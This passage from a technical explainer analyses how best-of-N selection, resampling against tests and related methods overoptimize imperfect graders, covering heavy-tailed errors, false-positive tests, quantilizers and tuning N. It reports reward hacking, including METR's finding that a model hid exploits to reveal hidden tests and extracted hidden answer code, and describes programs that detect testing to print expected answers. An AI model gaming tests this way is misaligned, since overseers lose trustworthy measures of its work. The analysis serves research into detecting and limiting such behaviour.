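The actual shifts are well below the limits because selection acts on both the true reward and the error. A grader that ranked outputs by error alone would raise the average error to 1.77 with 16 candidates, much closer to the limit of 1.92.

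In this model, the true reward never falls, however large N becomes. The overestimate also grows with N, so the winner's score becomes a less accurate measure of its absolute quality, but picking the top score remains the right choice. The KL budget alone doesn't protect quality here, since reversing the ranking would lower the true reward by 1.25 at the same K_N. A developer could use the score gain of 2.50 and the error limit of 1.92 to prove that the true reward had risen by at least 0.58.

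### High scores at almost no divergence

A distribution has *heavy tails* if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. Financial returns are a familiar example. With a heavy upper tail, E_base[exp(λX)] is infinite for every positive λ, so the last step of the proof gives no finite bound.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this isn't just a gap in the proof. If grader scores have heavy tails under the base policy, some policy exceeds any chosen average score while staying within any chosen KL divergence, however small. They constructed such a policy by taking a very high threshold t and raising the probability of exceeding it to c/t, where c is a constant. The other outputs keep their relative probabilities. Since the favoured outputs score more than t, they add at least about c to the average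 score. The divergence is approximately

(c/t) × log[ (c/t) / P_base(score > t) ]

Suppose a policy raises the average error by a fixed amount by moving probability of order 1/t onto outputs whose error exceeds a high threshold t. Its KL divergence from the original policy is roughly that probability times log(1/p), where p is the original probability of an error above t. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases. If they follow a standard normal distribution, the logarithm grows like t²/2, so the divergence increases with t.

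Suppose the share of base outputs with an error above t is 1/t³, for every t above 1. The table shows the effect of a policy that raises that share to 10/t.

| Threshold t | Share above t before | Share above t after | KL in nats | Rise in average error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | about 15 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | about 15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 | about 15 |

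The second policy has a smaller divergence than best-of-2. If the errors had followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.15 nats could have raised the average error by at most 0.55.

If the true reward has thin tails, the square-root bound still applies to it. With a scale of 1 and a divergence of 0.02 nats, the average true reward can change by at most 0.20. As the divergence approaches zero, any gain in true reward does too, while the grader score can rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. The divergence budget still prevents a large fall in average quality, but a high score is no longer evidence of improvement.

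If the true reward also has a heavy lower tail, the situation is worse, because a few outputs could be disastrous. Applying the same construction to the harm an output does gives a policy with a tiny KL divergence and an arbitrarily large average harm.

The theorem shows that these policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues thought that in reinforcement learning with a fixed KL penalty, the score and the divergence would more likely grow together, which could still improve the true reward. They worried more about training with a cap on the divergence. Once the score is very high, a policy gains more by making its exploits more extreme than by keeping its ordinary answers good.

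They also produced the effect deliberately by training a one-billion-parameter model on a reward model's score plus a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The training program adjusted its KL penalty to aim for a small fixed divergence. The grader score still passed one billion, and the answers filled up with "the".

### Best-of-N when errors have heavy tails

Best-of-N needs a great many candidates to copy these policies, because it can make an output at most N times as likely. Raising the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to 1%, as in the table's second row, would take about ten million candidates.

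This cap on the density ratio also provides a guarantee that needs only a finite variance. The shift in the mean equals the base policy's average of (r − 1)(X − mean). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the standard deviation of X times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Using Mroueh's bound on that divergence gives

shift ≤ standard deviation × (N−1)/√(2N−1)

For best-of-16, the limit is 2.7 standard deviations, compared with 1.9 for a bell curve. For best-of-1,000, it is 22, compared with 3.4. Heavy tails therefore raise the limit only a little at small N, but much more as N grows.

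In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied grader scores whose probability of exceeding t falls roughly like exp(−t^θ). A bell curve corresponds to θ = 2, and values below 1 give heavy tails. They proved that the best-of-N score grows no faster than about (log N)^(1/θ). When the probability is exactly exp(−t^θ) and θ = 1/2, the winner's average score rises from 13 with 16 candidates to 58 with 1,000. They concluded that best-of-N avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart for such distributions. But their bound applies only to the grader score, and the winner's true reward can fall even while that score grows slowly.

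Kwa and colleagues' analysis of score thresholds shows how heavy-tailed errors can produce high scores without high quality. Suppose that quality follows a standard bell curve, that the heavy-tailed errors from the table are independent of it, and that one output scores 20. An error above 20 occurs once in 8,000 outputs, whereas a quality of even 10 is practically impossible. The output is therefore almost certainly of ordinary quality with a huge error. If quality and error both followed bell curves of equal width, the most likely explanation would be 10 points of each.

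If a grader's error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of outputs scoring above a threshold provably returns to the base policy's average as the threshold rises. Increasing N in best-of-N selection has much the same effect because it raises the score an output needs to be selected.

One simulation drew up to 65,536 candidates and repeated each selection 100 times. The true reward had a standard deviation of 2, and the error had a standard deviation of 1 except in one case, where its variance was infinite. With bell-curve errors, the winner's true reward kept rising with N. The simulation also paired three heavy-tailed errors of finite variance with two distributions of true reward each. In five of these six combinations, the true reward rose at first and began to fall around N = 100 to 1,000, or 3.6 to 5.9 nats. In the sixth, it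 peaked much later. With the infinite-variance error, which had the heaviest tails, selection never produced a significant gain.

The initial rise occurs because most of the ordinary variation in scores comes from quality. Extreme errors appear only when there are many candidates. Excellent results from testing a heavy-tailed grader with 16 candidates therefore may not predict what happens with 1,000.

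### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. The scores were roughly bell-shaped for Starling on 16,000 sequences generated by Llama 2 7B-chat, and for the Pythia model on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous.

Random sampling can miss very rare outputs, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The sequences they found were too improbable under Llama to be much use for exploiting the grader. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by about 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

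More recent measurements also show thin tails for ordinary outputs. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, had a small Llama model complete partial answers to a competition mathematics problem, and scored 5,000 completions of each with Skywork-Reward-V2. The main body of the score distributions was irregular, but the upper tails closely followed a bell curve. They used bell curves fitted to the upper tails to predict best-of-N scores from far fewer than N samples.

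All these measurements are of the grader's score, and its error could have different tails. Kwa and colleagues thought heavy-tailed error unlikely when the score has thin tails, because the true reward would have to cancel the error out. A sample of several thousand outputs also gives little information about events much rarer than one in several thousand. This limitation matters less for best-of-16, which seldom reaches such outputs, than for training that actively searches for them.

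Zhang and colleagues trained a model to attack a Skywork reward model by sending it token sequences without the prompt. The sequences did not have to make sense. With a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail. The score from the Skywork model kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. When they replaced KL with Rényi divergence, which penalises large density ratios more heavily, the separate model's score levelled off instead. They used the same penalty coefficient throughout, and Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL, so part of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty.

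### Thin-tailed errors that depend on quality

If reward models have thin-tailed errors, the decline in the gold score that Gao and colleagues observed needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggested that the errors depend on the true reward, for example because features that raise the grader's score also make answers worse. They hadn't tested OpenAI's graders, so they couldn't rule out heavy-tailed errors in them.

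If the grader's errors depend on quality, they can remove the benefit of further selection even when they have thin tails and average zero at every level of quality. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a standard bell curve. The grader makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on outputs whose quality is between −1 and 1, and no errors on the rest. At large N, the winner almost always comes from this middle group, because large errors there are much more common than exceptional quality. Kwa and colleagues gave the limit of the winner's quality as 0. The correct limit is 1, the top of the middle group, but their point stands because further selection can't raise quality beyond that.

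El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising a measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Kwa and colleagues' result for independent errors is the weak form, since quality returns to where it started. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and gives an example of the strong form, in which the true goal is never negative and its average falls to zero as the measured score rises. Among the heavy-tailed errors in this example, those with somewhat lighter tails make the goal fall faster, so tail thickness alone doesn't determine the damage.

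The square-root bound doesn't assume independence, so it still limits the damage when errors depend on quality. But to show that selection will help, a developer needs evidence about how error and quality are related.

### Why clipping scores isn't enough

Clipping the scores to a fixed range is a simple response to heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded score prevents catastrophic Goodhart in reinforcement learning, because a policy can no longer gain much from a tiny chance of an enormous score. Researchers who train models on Atari games routinely clip changes in the game score to between −1 and 1.

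Compressing a grader's scores doesn't change which sample best-of-N picks, as long as the scores stay in the same order. Zhang and colleagues created heavy-tailed scores for some of their training experiments by raising each score to a power of up to 10 and keeping its sign. Best-of-N would pick the same winner with either set of scores. Squeezing the heavy-tailed scores in Kwa and colleagues' simulation into the range from 0 to 1, without reordering them, would also leave every winner the same, so the true reward would still decline. The difference between the new score and the true reward could have thin tails, but it would depend on quality in a way that preserved the decline.

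A hard cap on the grader's score affects best-of-N because it creates ties. Suppose 1% of base outputs reach the cap and the program picks among tied candidates at random. With many more than 100 candidates, the winner is nearly always a random member of that 1%, so the divergence levels off at log 100, or about 4.6 nats, and the average true reward stops changing. A low enough cap would prevent the decline in the simulation, but too low a cap would also discard useful differences between good answers. Choosing the cap, like choosing N, requires measuring the true reward.

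Clipping can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true reward is profit. If a developer clips the agent's score, a large loss and a ruinous one can be scored the same. The clipped score has thin tails, but profits have heavy tails, so the error, which is the difference between the score and the actual profit, has heavy tails too.

Capping a grader's scores doesn't correct its ranking, even where the true reward is bounded. A bad answer scored at the cap still beats a good answer scored below it, even if the grader rarely makes such an error.

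## Programs selected by tests that miss some errors

A suite of software tests gives only two scores, pass and fail, so every passing program ties for the top. A common way to use one is *resampling*: generate programs until one passes, and return it. Let w be the pass rate, the share of the base policy's programs that pass. By OpenAI's rule for taking the first sample that falls in a given set, the divergence is

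KL = log(1/w)

The pass rate also counts *false positives*, wrong programs that pass because the tests miss their errors. The table compares two prompts under the assumption that every correct program passes.

| | Easier prompt | Harder prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct programs | 10% | 0.1% |
| Wrong programs that pass | 5% | 1% |
| Pass rate, w | 15% | 1.1% |
| KL in nats | 1.90 | 4.51 |
| Accepted programs that are correct | 67% | 9% |
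| Average attempts until one passes | 7 | 91 |

More sampling doesn't change the divergence or the accuracy of the accepted programs. The attempts are independent, so for a given prompt, a program that passes on the 500th attempt is as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first. As N grows, best-of-N with random tie-breaking approaches the same divergence, log(1/w), and the same accuracy. Its divergence levels off in a similar way when a prompt has only a few likely answers.

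The divergence depends on how rare passing programs are, whether or not they are correct. If the harder prompt's tests caught every wrong program, the divergence would rise from 4.51 to 6.91 nats and all accepted programs would be correct.

### Why accuracy falls across many prompts

Accuracy on each prompt stays constant as the number of attempts rises, but accuracy over a set of prompts can still fall. Suppose half the prompts are like the easier one above, half are like the harder one, and the program gives up after a fixed number of attempts.

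| Attempts allowed | Prompts with a correct program accepted | Prompts with a wrong program accepted | Accuracy of accepted programs |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | 3% | 63% |
| 10 | 27% | 18% | 60% |
| 100 | 36% | 47% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 38% | 62% | 38% |

Nearly all the easier prompts get a passing program within a few dozen attempts. After that, almost every new pass comes from a harder prompt, where 91% of passing programs are wrong. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit here is 12 attempts.

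*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this effect with models of the time on HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short programming tasks whose original tests are incomplete. The original tests served as the grader, and the much larger test suites written later, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, served as the true reward. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and at least 50 per MBPP task. One HumanEval task is to return the positive numbers in a list. A wrong program that converted decimals to integers passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

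Weaker models produced more false positives. For many of them, even the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model. So these models couldn't match GPT-4o by resampling, no matter how many attempts they had.

The researchers then gave each correct program a value of 1, subtracted a fixed penalty for each false positive, and counted a task with no passing program as 0. They shuffled the 200 programs for each HumanEval task 1,000 times to estimate the average result for every limit on attempts. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models tested. When the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero. The Code Llama models' false-positive rates rose more slowly than those of the Llama 3.1 models, so their best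 limits were much higher when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain this difference.

They also fitted a simple model with easy and hard tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of the tasks were easy, and each attempt had an 87% chance of producing a correct program on an easy task and a 13% chance on a hard one. The tests passed a quarter of the wrong programs. At these rates, a program that passes on the first attempt is wrong 16% of the time, and one that passes on the third attempt is wrong 58% of the time, because most tasks still unsolved by then are hard.

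### Errors that current tests miss

Benchmarks have become harder since 2024, but their tests still miss many errors. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) re-examined SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of 500 software problems described earlier. They collected 11,041 patches (changes to a codebase) that the 30 top-ranked coding agents had written and that had passed the benchmark's tests. They then used a language model to write more tests in two stages. In one stage, the model wrote tests for code that the patch affected but no test ran. In the other, it generated wrong patches that passed all existing tests, then wrote tests to catch them.

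The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the patches (19.8%). The leading agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. In one problem, the code had to convert a database password to text before passing it to another program. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

Some of the added tests were initially too strict. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that, for 53 of the 500 problems, the new tests at first required particular behaviour of the reference patch that other valid fixes might not share. Yu and colleagues revised or removed these tests before the main evaluation, but the initial problem shows that failing stronger tests doesn't prove a patch is wrong.

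A formal proof covers every input that a specification allows, instead of a few examples. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for all 500 problems and checked patches by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 against them. About a quarter of the patches that passed every hidden test behaved incorrectly on at least one input. This is fairly close to the 19.8% from SWE-ABS, although the two studies used different models and methods.

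Human reviewers reject even more patches, though for a wider range of reasons. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The maintainers were inconsistent, accepting only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had already merged. After METR adjusted for this, they would still have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests. Some rejections were for poor code quality, so the share of patches that didn't work was smaller.

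These studies measure errors in patches that passed a benchmark's tests, usually after a single attempt. They don't show how much worse the errors would get with resampling. A coding agent also can't normally see the benchmark's hidden tests, so a developer has to select patches using the repository's visible tests or new ones.

### When better tests reject correct programs

Adding tests cannot increase the number of wrong programs that pass, but it can cause correct programs to fail. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes 257 programming problems with additional generated tests. The share of wrong programs that passed fell for 120 of them, but the share of correct programs that passed fell for 134. The extra tests can still be worthwhile. On one problem, they removed 26 false positives and rejected only three programs previously marked as correct.

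New tests raise the KL divergence whether they catch wrong programs or reject correct ones. Suppose a developer adds tests for the easier prompt, where 10% of programs are correct and 5% are wrong but pass. If the new tests catch four-fifths of those wrong programs, the pass rate falls to 11%, the divergence is 2.21 nats, and 91% of accepted programs are correct. If they instead reject half of the correct programs and catch no wrong ones, the divergence is almost the same, at 2.30 nats, but only 50% of accepted programs are correct.

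Bayes' rule gives the effect of any set of tests on the odds that a program is correct:

odds after passing = odds before × (share of correct programs that pass) / (share of wrong programs that pass)

Testing therefore helps only if correct programs pass more often than wrong ones. Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people and left open what happens when language models write them. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives some evidence. Four models each wrote test suites from a specification, and the researchers ran the suites on a correct human-written implementation and on wrong implementations.

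| Model that wrote the tests | Suites that passed the correct implementation | Suites that failed wrong implementations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 36% | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30% | 51% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42% | 84% |

If these rates applied to a prompt where half the programs are correct, selecting with GLM-5.2's tests would raise the accuracy to 72%. Selecting with Fable 5's tests would lower it to 39%, because wrong programs would pass more often than correct ones. The rate for Fable 5 is very uncertain (95% interval 1% to 29%) because that model had produced wrong implementations in only seven repositories.

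Formal verification has a similar weakness when a model has to write its own specification. Giving Opus 4.8 a correct formal specification raised the share of problems it solved from 85% to 95%, but writing its own specification brought no gain. Only 56% of the specifications the model wrote passed Ma and colleagues' audit. Most of the others covered only part of the required behaviour, so a wrong program could be formally verified against them.

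### A cap on N limits rare exploits

An *exploit* is an output that gets a high score by taking advantage of a fault in the grader. A program might, for example, detect that it is being tested and print the expected answer. Suppose the base policy produces an exploit with probability p. By the limit derived earlier for any grader, best-of-N returns one with probability at most

1 − (1−p)^N

If p is one in 10,000, best-of-100 returns an exploit at most 1% of the time.

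A developer who knows only that the divergence is at most 3.6 nats, the best-of-N bound for 100 candidates, can rule out much less. Let q be the probability of an exploit after selection. Grouping all outputs into exploits and everything else can't increase the divergence, so

q log(q/p) + (1−q) log[ (1−q)/(1−p) ] ≤ K

The left side is at least q log(1/p) − log 2, because the entropy of a two-way choice is never more than log 2. Rearranging gives

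q ≤ (K + log 2) / log(1/p)

For K = 3.6 and p = 1/10,000, the limit is 47%. A training method could nearly reach this limit with 3.6 nats by raising the exploit's share while keeping the relative probabilities of all other outputs the same.

| N | K_N in nats | Most exploits that N allows | Limit calculated from K_N alone |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.04% | 14% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.16% | 27% |
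| 100 | 3.62 | 1.0% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 9.5% | 72% |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 63% | 97% |

K_N is calculated from N, but converting N to nats discards the limit on how much likelier any single output can become. Limiting N therefore protects against rare exploits much better than setting the corresponding KL budget.

Resampling without a limit on attempts loses this protection. It can multiply an output's probability by up to 1/w, which is 6.7 for the easier prompt but has no upper limit in general. If the model can't solve a task, and the only passing programs are exploits that it writes once in 10,000 attempts on average, unlimited resampling will always return an exploit. Stopping after 100 failed attempts and returning nothing would reduce the chance of returning an exploit to about 1%.

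### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor designed *quantilizers* to limit this ratio directly. A quantilizer picks an action at random from the top fraction of a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, instead of taking the best available action. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, states the main guarantee, which is that picking from the top 10% has an expected cost of at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and picking from the top 1% at most 100 times.

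If costs are never negative, picking from the top 1/N of actions raises the average cost at most N-fold, because it makes each action at most N times more likely. The same argument works for best-of-N. A cap on N therefore limits the expected harm, which takes severity into account, if the developer knows the average harm of the base policy's outputs. For example, if the base policy causes an average of $1 of damage per answer, best-of-100 causes at most $100 on average.

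Taylor also showed that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this kind of guarantee. With a maximum ratio of 100, a quantilizer's choice has an average rank of 99.5%, compared with 99.0% for best-of-100. One commenter discussing *Explained Simply*, a LessWrong introduction to quantilizers, described best-of-N as simpler and almost as good.

The guarantee depends on the quality of the base distribution. Taylor assumed a trustworthy one, but a language model may already produce harmful outputs fairly often. MIRI also noted that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The cost ratio can multiply when the harm depends on a combination of choices, as it did for flaws that required unusual steps in two blocks.

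### The risk over many answers

Even independent choices add up. If each answer has a one-in-10,000 chance of being an exploit, the chance of at least one in 10,000 answers is 63%. With best-of-100 and a grader that ranks exploits first, the chance reaches 63% after only 100 answers. Both cases involve 10,000 candidates, and for m answers to similar prompts, the limit is

chance of at least one exploit ≤ 1 − (1−p)^(N × m)

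To keep the chance of any exploit below 1% over 10,000 answers with N = 100, the exploit rate per sample, p, would have to be about one in 100 million. A developer can't confirm a rate that low by random sampling. Finding no exploits in n samples shows with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above one in 100 million would take about 300 million samples. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would still take about 30,000 samples.

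Exploits are common in some current models. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same agent software. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

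METR didn't publish a cheating rate, but its estimate of the model's *time horizon* depended heavily on how it scored cheating. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust. It also cautioned that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

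Suppose a model writes an exploit in 1% of its attempts. On a task where another 15% of its programs pass without an exploit, resampling returns an exploit about 6% of the time, because the tests score exploits the same as the other passing programs. On a task where nothing else passes, resampling returns an exploit 15% of the time with 16 attempts and 63% of the time with 100.

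## Finding the number of samples at which quality peaks

Capping N keeps rare exploits from being selected often, but the N that gives the best average quality depends on where in its ranking the grader starts to go wrong. Gao and colleagues located the peak in quality by fitting a curve to gold scores. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied how the true reward changes with N and derived a condition for the peak that doesn't require a particular curve.

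### The condition for a peak

The derivation again uses an output's rank u, the share of the base policy's outputs with a lower grader score. Let g(u) be the average true reward of outputs at rank u. The winner's rank has density N u^(N−1), so the average true reward under best-of-N is

f(N) = ∫₀¹ g(u) · N u^(N−1) du

Treating N as a continuous number and differentiating gives

f′(N) = ∫₀¹ g(u) · (1/N + log u) · N u^(N−1) du

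The right side is the average of g(u) × (1/N + log u) over the winners, and at a peak it is zero.

The factor 1/N + log u is positive for ranks u above e^(−1/N) and negative for ranks below it. For N = 5, the boundary is at the 82nd percentile. Increasing N slightly makes winners above the boundary more likely and winners below it less likely. Because log u averages −1/N over the winners, the condition for a peak is equivalent to zero covariance between the true reward and log u among the winners. Increasing N therefore improves quality as long as higher-ranked winners tend to have higher true reward.

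### A grader that overrates its top outputs

Suppose the true reward at rank u is

g(u) = u − u^25

For most outputs the second term is tiny and the grader ranks them correctly, but among the highest-scoring outputs the second term dominates. The true reward is 0.50 at the median score, 0.84 at the 87th percentile, 0.21 at the 99th and 0 for the highest-scoring output.

The average of u^k over the winners is N/(N+k), so

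f(N) = N/(N+1) − N/(N+25)

The derivative is 1/(N+1)² − 25/(N+25)², which is zero when N + 25 = 5(N + 1). Quality therefore peaks at N = 5.

| N | K_N in nats | Winner's average score rank | Winner's average true reward |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.83 | **0.67** |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| 25 | 2.26 | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.98 | 0.27 |

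At N = 25 the selected outputs are no better than unselected ones, and at N = 64 they are much worse. The score rank rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the grader's scores would not notice the decline in quality. The peak is fairly flat, and any N from 3 to 8 keeps at least 88% of the maximum gain.

If m replaces 25 in the formula, quality peaks at N = √m and the gain disappears at N = m. A larger m means the grader overrates a smaller share of outputs. With m = 10,000, the peak is at N = 100, or 3.62 nats. Optimisation pressure of 2.26 nats would therefore eliminate the entire gain with the m = 25 grader but stop short of the peak with the m = 10,000 grader.

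### Four patterns, and a gap in the theorem

Khalaf and colleagues' main theorem concerns selection methods in which a stronger setting always shifts probability towards higher ranks. Best-of-N is one of them, since raising N from N₁ to N₂ multiplies the density at rank u by an amount proportional to u^(N₂−N₁). For any bounded true reward, they concluded, the average true reward either moves in one direction as N grows or turns exactly once. The slope of g at the two ends of the ranking determines which of four patterns occurs:

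| Pattern | True reward among the lowest-scoring outputs | True reward among the highest-scoring outputs | As N grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | rises with score | rises with score | quality rises |
| Reward hacking | rises with score | falls with score | quality rises, then falls |
| "Reward grokking" | falls with score | rises with score | quality falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | falls with score | falls with score | quality falls |

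The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose that in the example above the highest-scoring outputs, roughly the top one in 2,500, are excellent, so that g(u) = u − u^25 + u^2500. The average true reward is then 0.67 at N = 5, 0.18 at N = 250 and 0.80 at N = 10,000, so it has two turning points. The proof applies a result about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with N.

A narrower version does hold for best-of-N. Integrating by parts gives

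f′(N) = ∫₀¹ g′(u) · u^N · (−log u) du

As N grows, the factor u^N steadily shifts weight towards the top of the grader's ranking, so f′ changes sign at most as many times as g′. If the true reward rises and falls at most once along that ranking, as u − u^25 does, its average has at most one turning point as N varies.

The slopes at the two ends also don't determine how quality changes with N in practice, because N can't be less than 1. If quality is highest near the 30th percentile and falls off on both sides, the formula puts the peak below N = 1, so every increase in N makes the outputs worse.

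### HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues turned the peak condition into an algorithm, HedgeTune. It takes a set of outputs that have both a grader score and a true score, and converts the grader scores to ranks. For a trial value of N, it adds up

(true score) × (1/N + log u) × N u^(N−1)

over the outputs. It then searches for the N at which the sum is zero and rounds to the nearest whole number. The calculation needs only the two sets of scores, with no access to the model, and a developer does it once, before deployment.

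For ordinary best-of-N, a developer could also use the WebGPT estimator described earlier. Comparing its averages for every N would find the highest point even if quality has several peaks, whereas a search for a zero could stop at a lower peak or a trough. HedgeTune also handles two other selection methods, whose settings can take any positive value.

### Soft best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-N draws N candidates and picks candidate i with probability

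exp(λ · score_i) / Σ exp(λ · score_j)

where the sum runs over all N candidates. The parameter λ sets how strongly selection favours high scores. If three candidates score 1, 2 and 3, then λ = 1 gives them probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%, and λ = 3 gives the top one 95%. At λ = 0 the choice is an ordinary draw from the base policy, and as λ grows the method approaches best-of-N. Unlike best-of-N, it depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ.

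Soft selection also lowers the limit on how much likelier an output can become. Suppose scores lie between 0 and R. A candidate has the best chance of selection when it scores R and all the others score 0, so its density ratio is at most

N / (1 + (N−1) e^(−λR))

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* gives the logarithm of this expression as a bound on the KL divergence. With R = 1, λ = 2 and 64 candidates, an output becomes at most 6.7 times as likely, and the divergence is at most 1.90 nats, compared with 3.17 for ordinary best-of-64. The ratio never exceeds e^(λR), which is 7.4 here, however large N becomes. A developer who fixes λ can therefore draw more candidates without making a rare exploit more than e^(λR) times as likely.

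Tuning soft best-of-N means choosing both N and λ. Khalaf and colleagues proposed *Best-of-Poisson* as an alternative with one parameter, μ. The program draws a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, generates that many outputs and keeps the highest-scoring. The winner's rank is below x with probability x · e^(−μ(1−x)), and differentiating gives its density:

(μx + 1) · e^(μ(x−1))

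The density at the top is μ + 1, the average number of samples, so no output becomes more than μ + 1 times as likely. Because μ doesn't have to be a whole number, the method can reach divergences that best-of-N can't, such as those between 0 and 0.19 nats.

For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, Best-of-Poisson needs at most 0.007 nats more than the theoretical minimum for the same average grader score. The policy that achieves this minimum multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to exp(λ · score). Soft best-of-N approaches this policy as N grows.

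A policy that raises the grader's score more for the same divergence can raise the true reward less. In the example with u − u^25, the minimum-divergence policy with λ = 6 has the same 0.81 nats as best-of-5 and a slightly higher average score rank (0.836 against 0.833). But its true reward is lower (0.65 against 0.67) because it makes the overrated top outputs six times as likely, rather than five. Best-of-Poisson's true reward also peaks at 0.65.

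### Experiments with hedged selection

In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and treated a reward model's scores as the true reward. They built a faulty grader by reversing the ranking of the best summaries and leaving the others unchanged. The reversed share ranged from the top 5% to the top 20%. They measured success as the chance that the selected summary's true reward was at least 10% higher than a random summary's.

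With every version of the grader, success rose and then fell as N increased, and HedgeTune found the peak. When only the top 5% was reversed, soft best-of-N with the best λ did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-N at roughly 50 candidates and above. This was a favourable test because the grader was perfect everywhere except in one known region.

The second experiment used trained graders. A separate reward model, AlpacaRM, supplied the true scores for 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. The researchers trained small graders on between 10,000 and 80,000 of AlpacaRM's preferences. In some runs, they first flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They repeated each run with four random seeds.

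True reward rose and then fell as N grew with only some of the trained graders. In some runs it declined from the start, so not selecting at all worked best. In others it fell or stayed flat over small and moderate N and then rose. Where there was a peak, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ matched it and then stayed nearly level as N grew. But the researchers chose λ using the true scores, so the curves show what the best λ can achieve, not how well a λ chosen on some prompts works on others.

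The robot experiments described earlier were a less favourable test, and soft selection helped only a little there.

### What it costs to find the peak

Every way of locating the peak needs true scores for a sample of outputs. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a language-model judge or a larger reward model that takes too much compute to run on every candidate. The estimated peak is then only as accurate as that judge or reward model, and a developer who can't score many outputs may not find the peak.

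Rare errors are the hardest to calibrate for. With m = 10,000, the grader overrates roughly the top one in 10,000 outputs. A calibration pool of 1,000 outputs would usually contain none of these, so quality would appear to keep rising past the real peak at N = 100.

The peak can also differ between prompts. Suppose half the prompts have m = 25, with a peak at N = 5, and half have m = 10,000, with a peak at N = 100. The best shared setting is N = 8, which gives an average true reward of 0.77. Choosing N separately for each prompt would give 0.82. Using N = 100 for every prompt would give 0.59, because the average for the first half would drop to 0.19.

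Replacing the grader changes the ranking, which can move the peak. Changing the base policy can also move it, even with the same grader, because each output is ranked relative to the others the policy produces. A developer who updates the model regularly would have to repeat the calibration, although the peak barely moved between OpenAI's two policy sizes.

### Pessimism about the grader's errors

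Several researchers have tried to change the selection rule so that a large N does less harm. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses how far best-of-N can fall short of a better target policy and presents an alternative.

In their analysis, ε is the grader's root-mean-square error on the base policy's outputs. The coverage coefficient C is the average ratio of the target policy's density to the base policy's, taken over the target's outputs. A high C means that good outputs are rare under the base policy. For example, if the base policy is correct 5% of the time, and the target gives only correct answers in the same proportions as the base policy does, C is 20.

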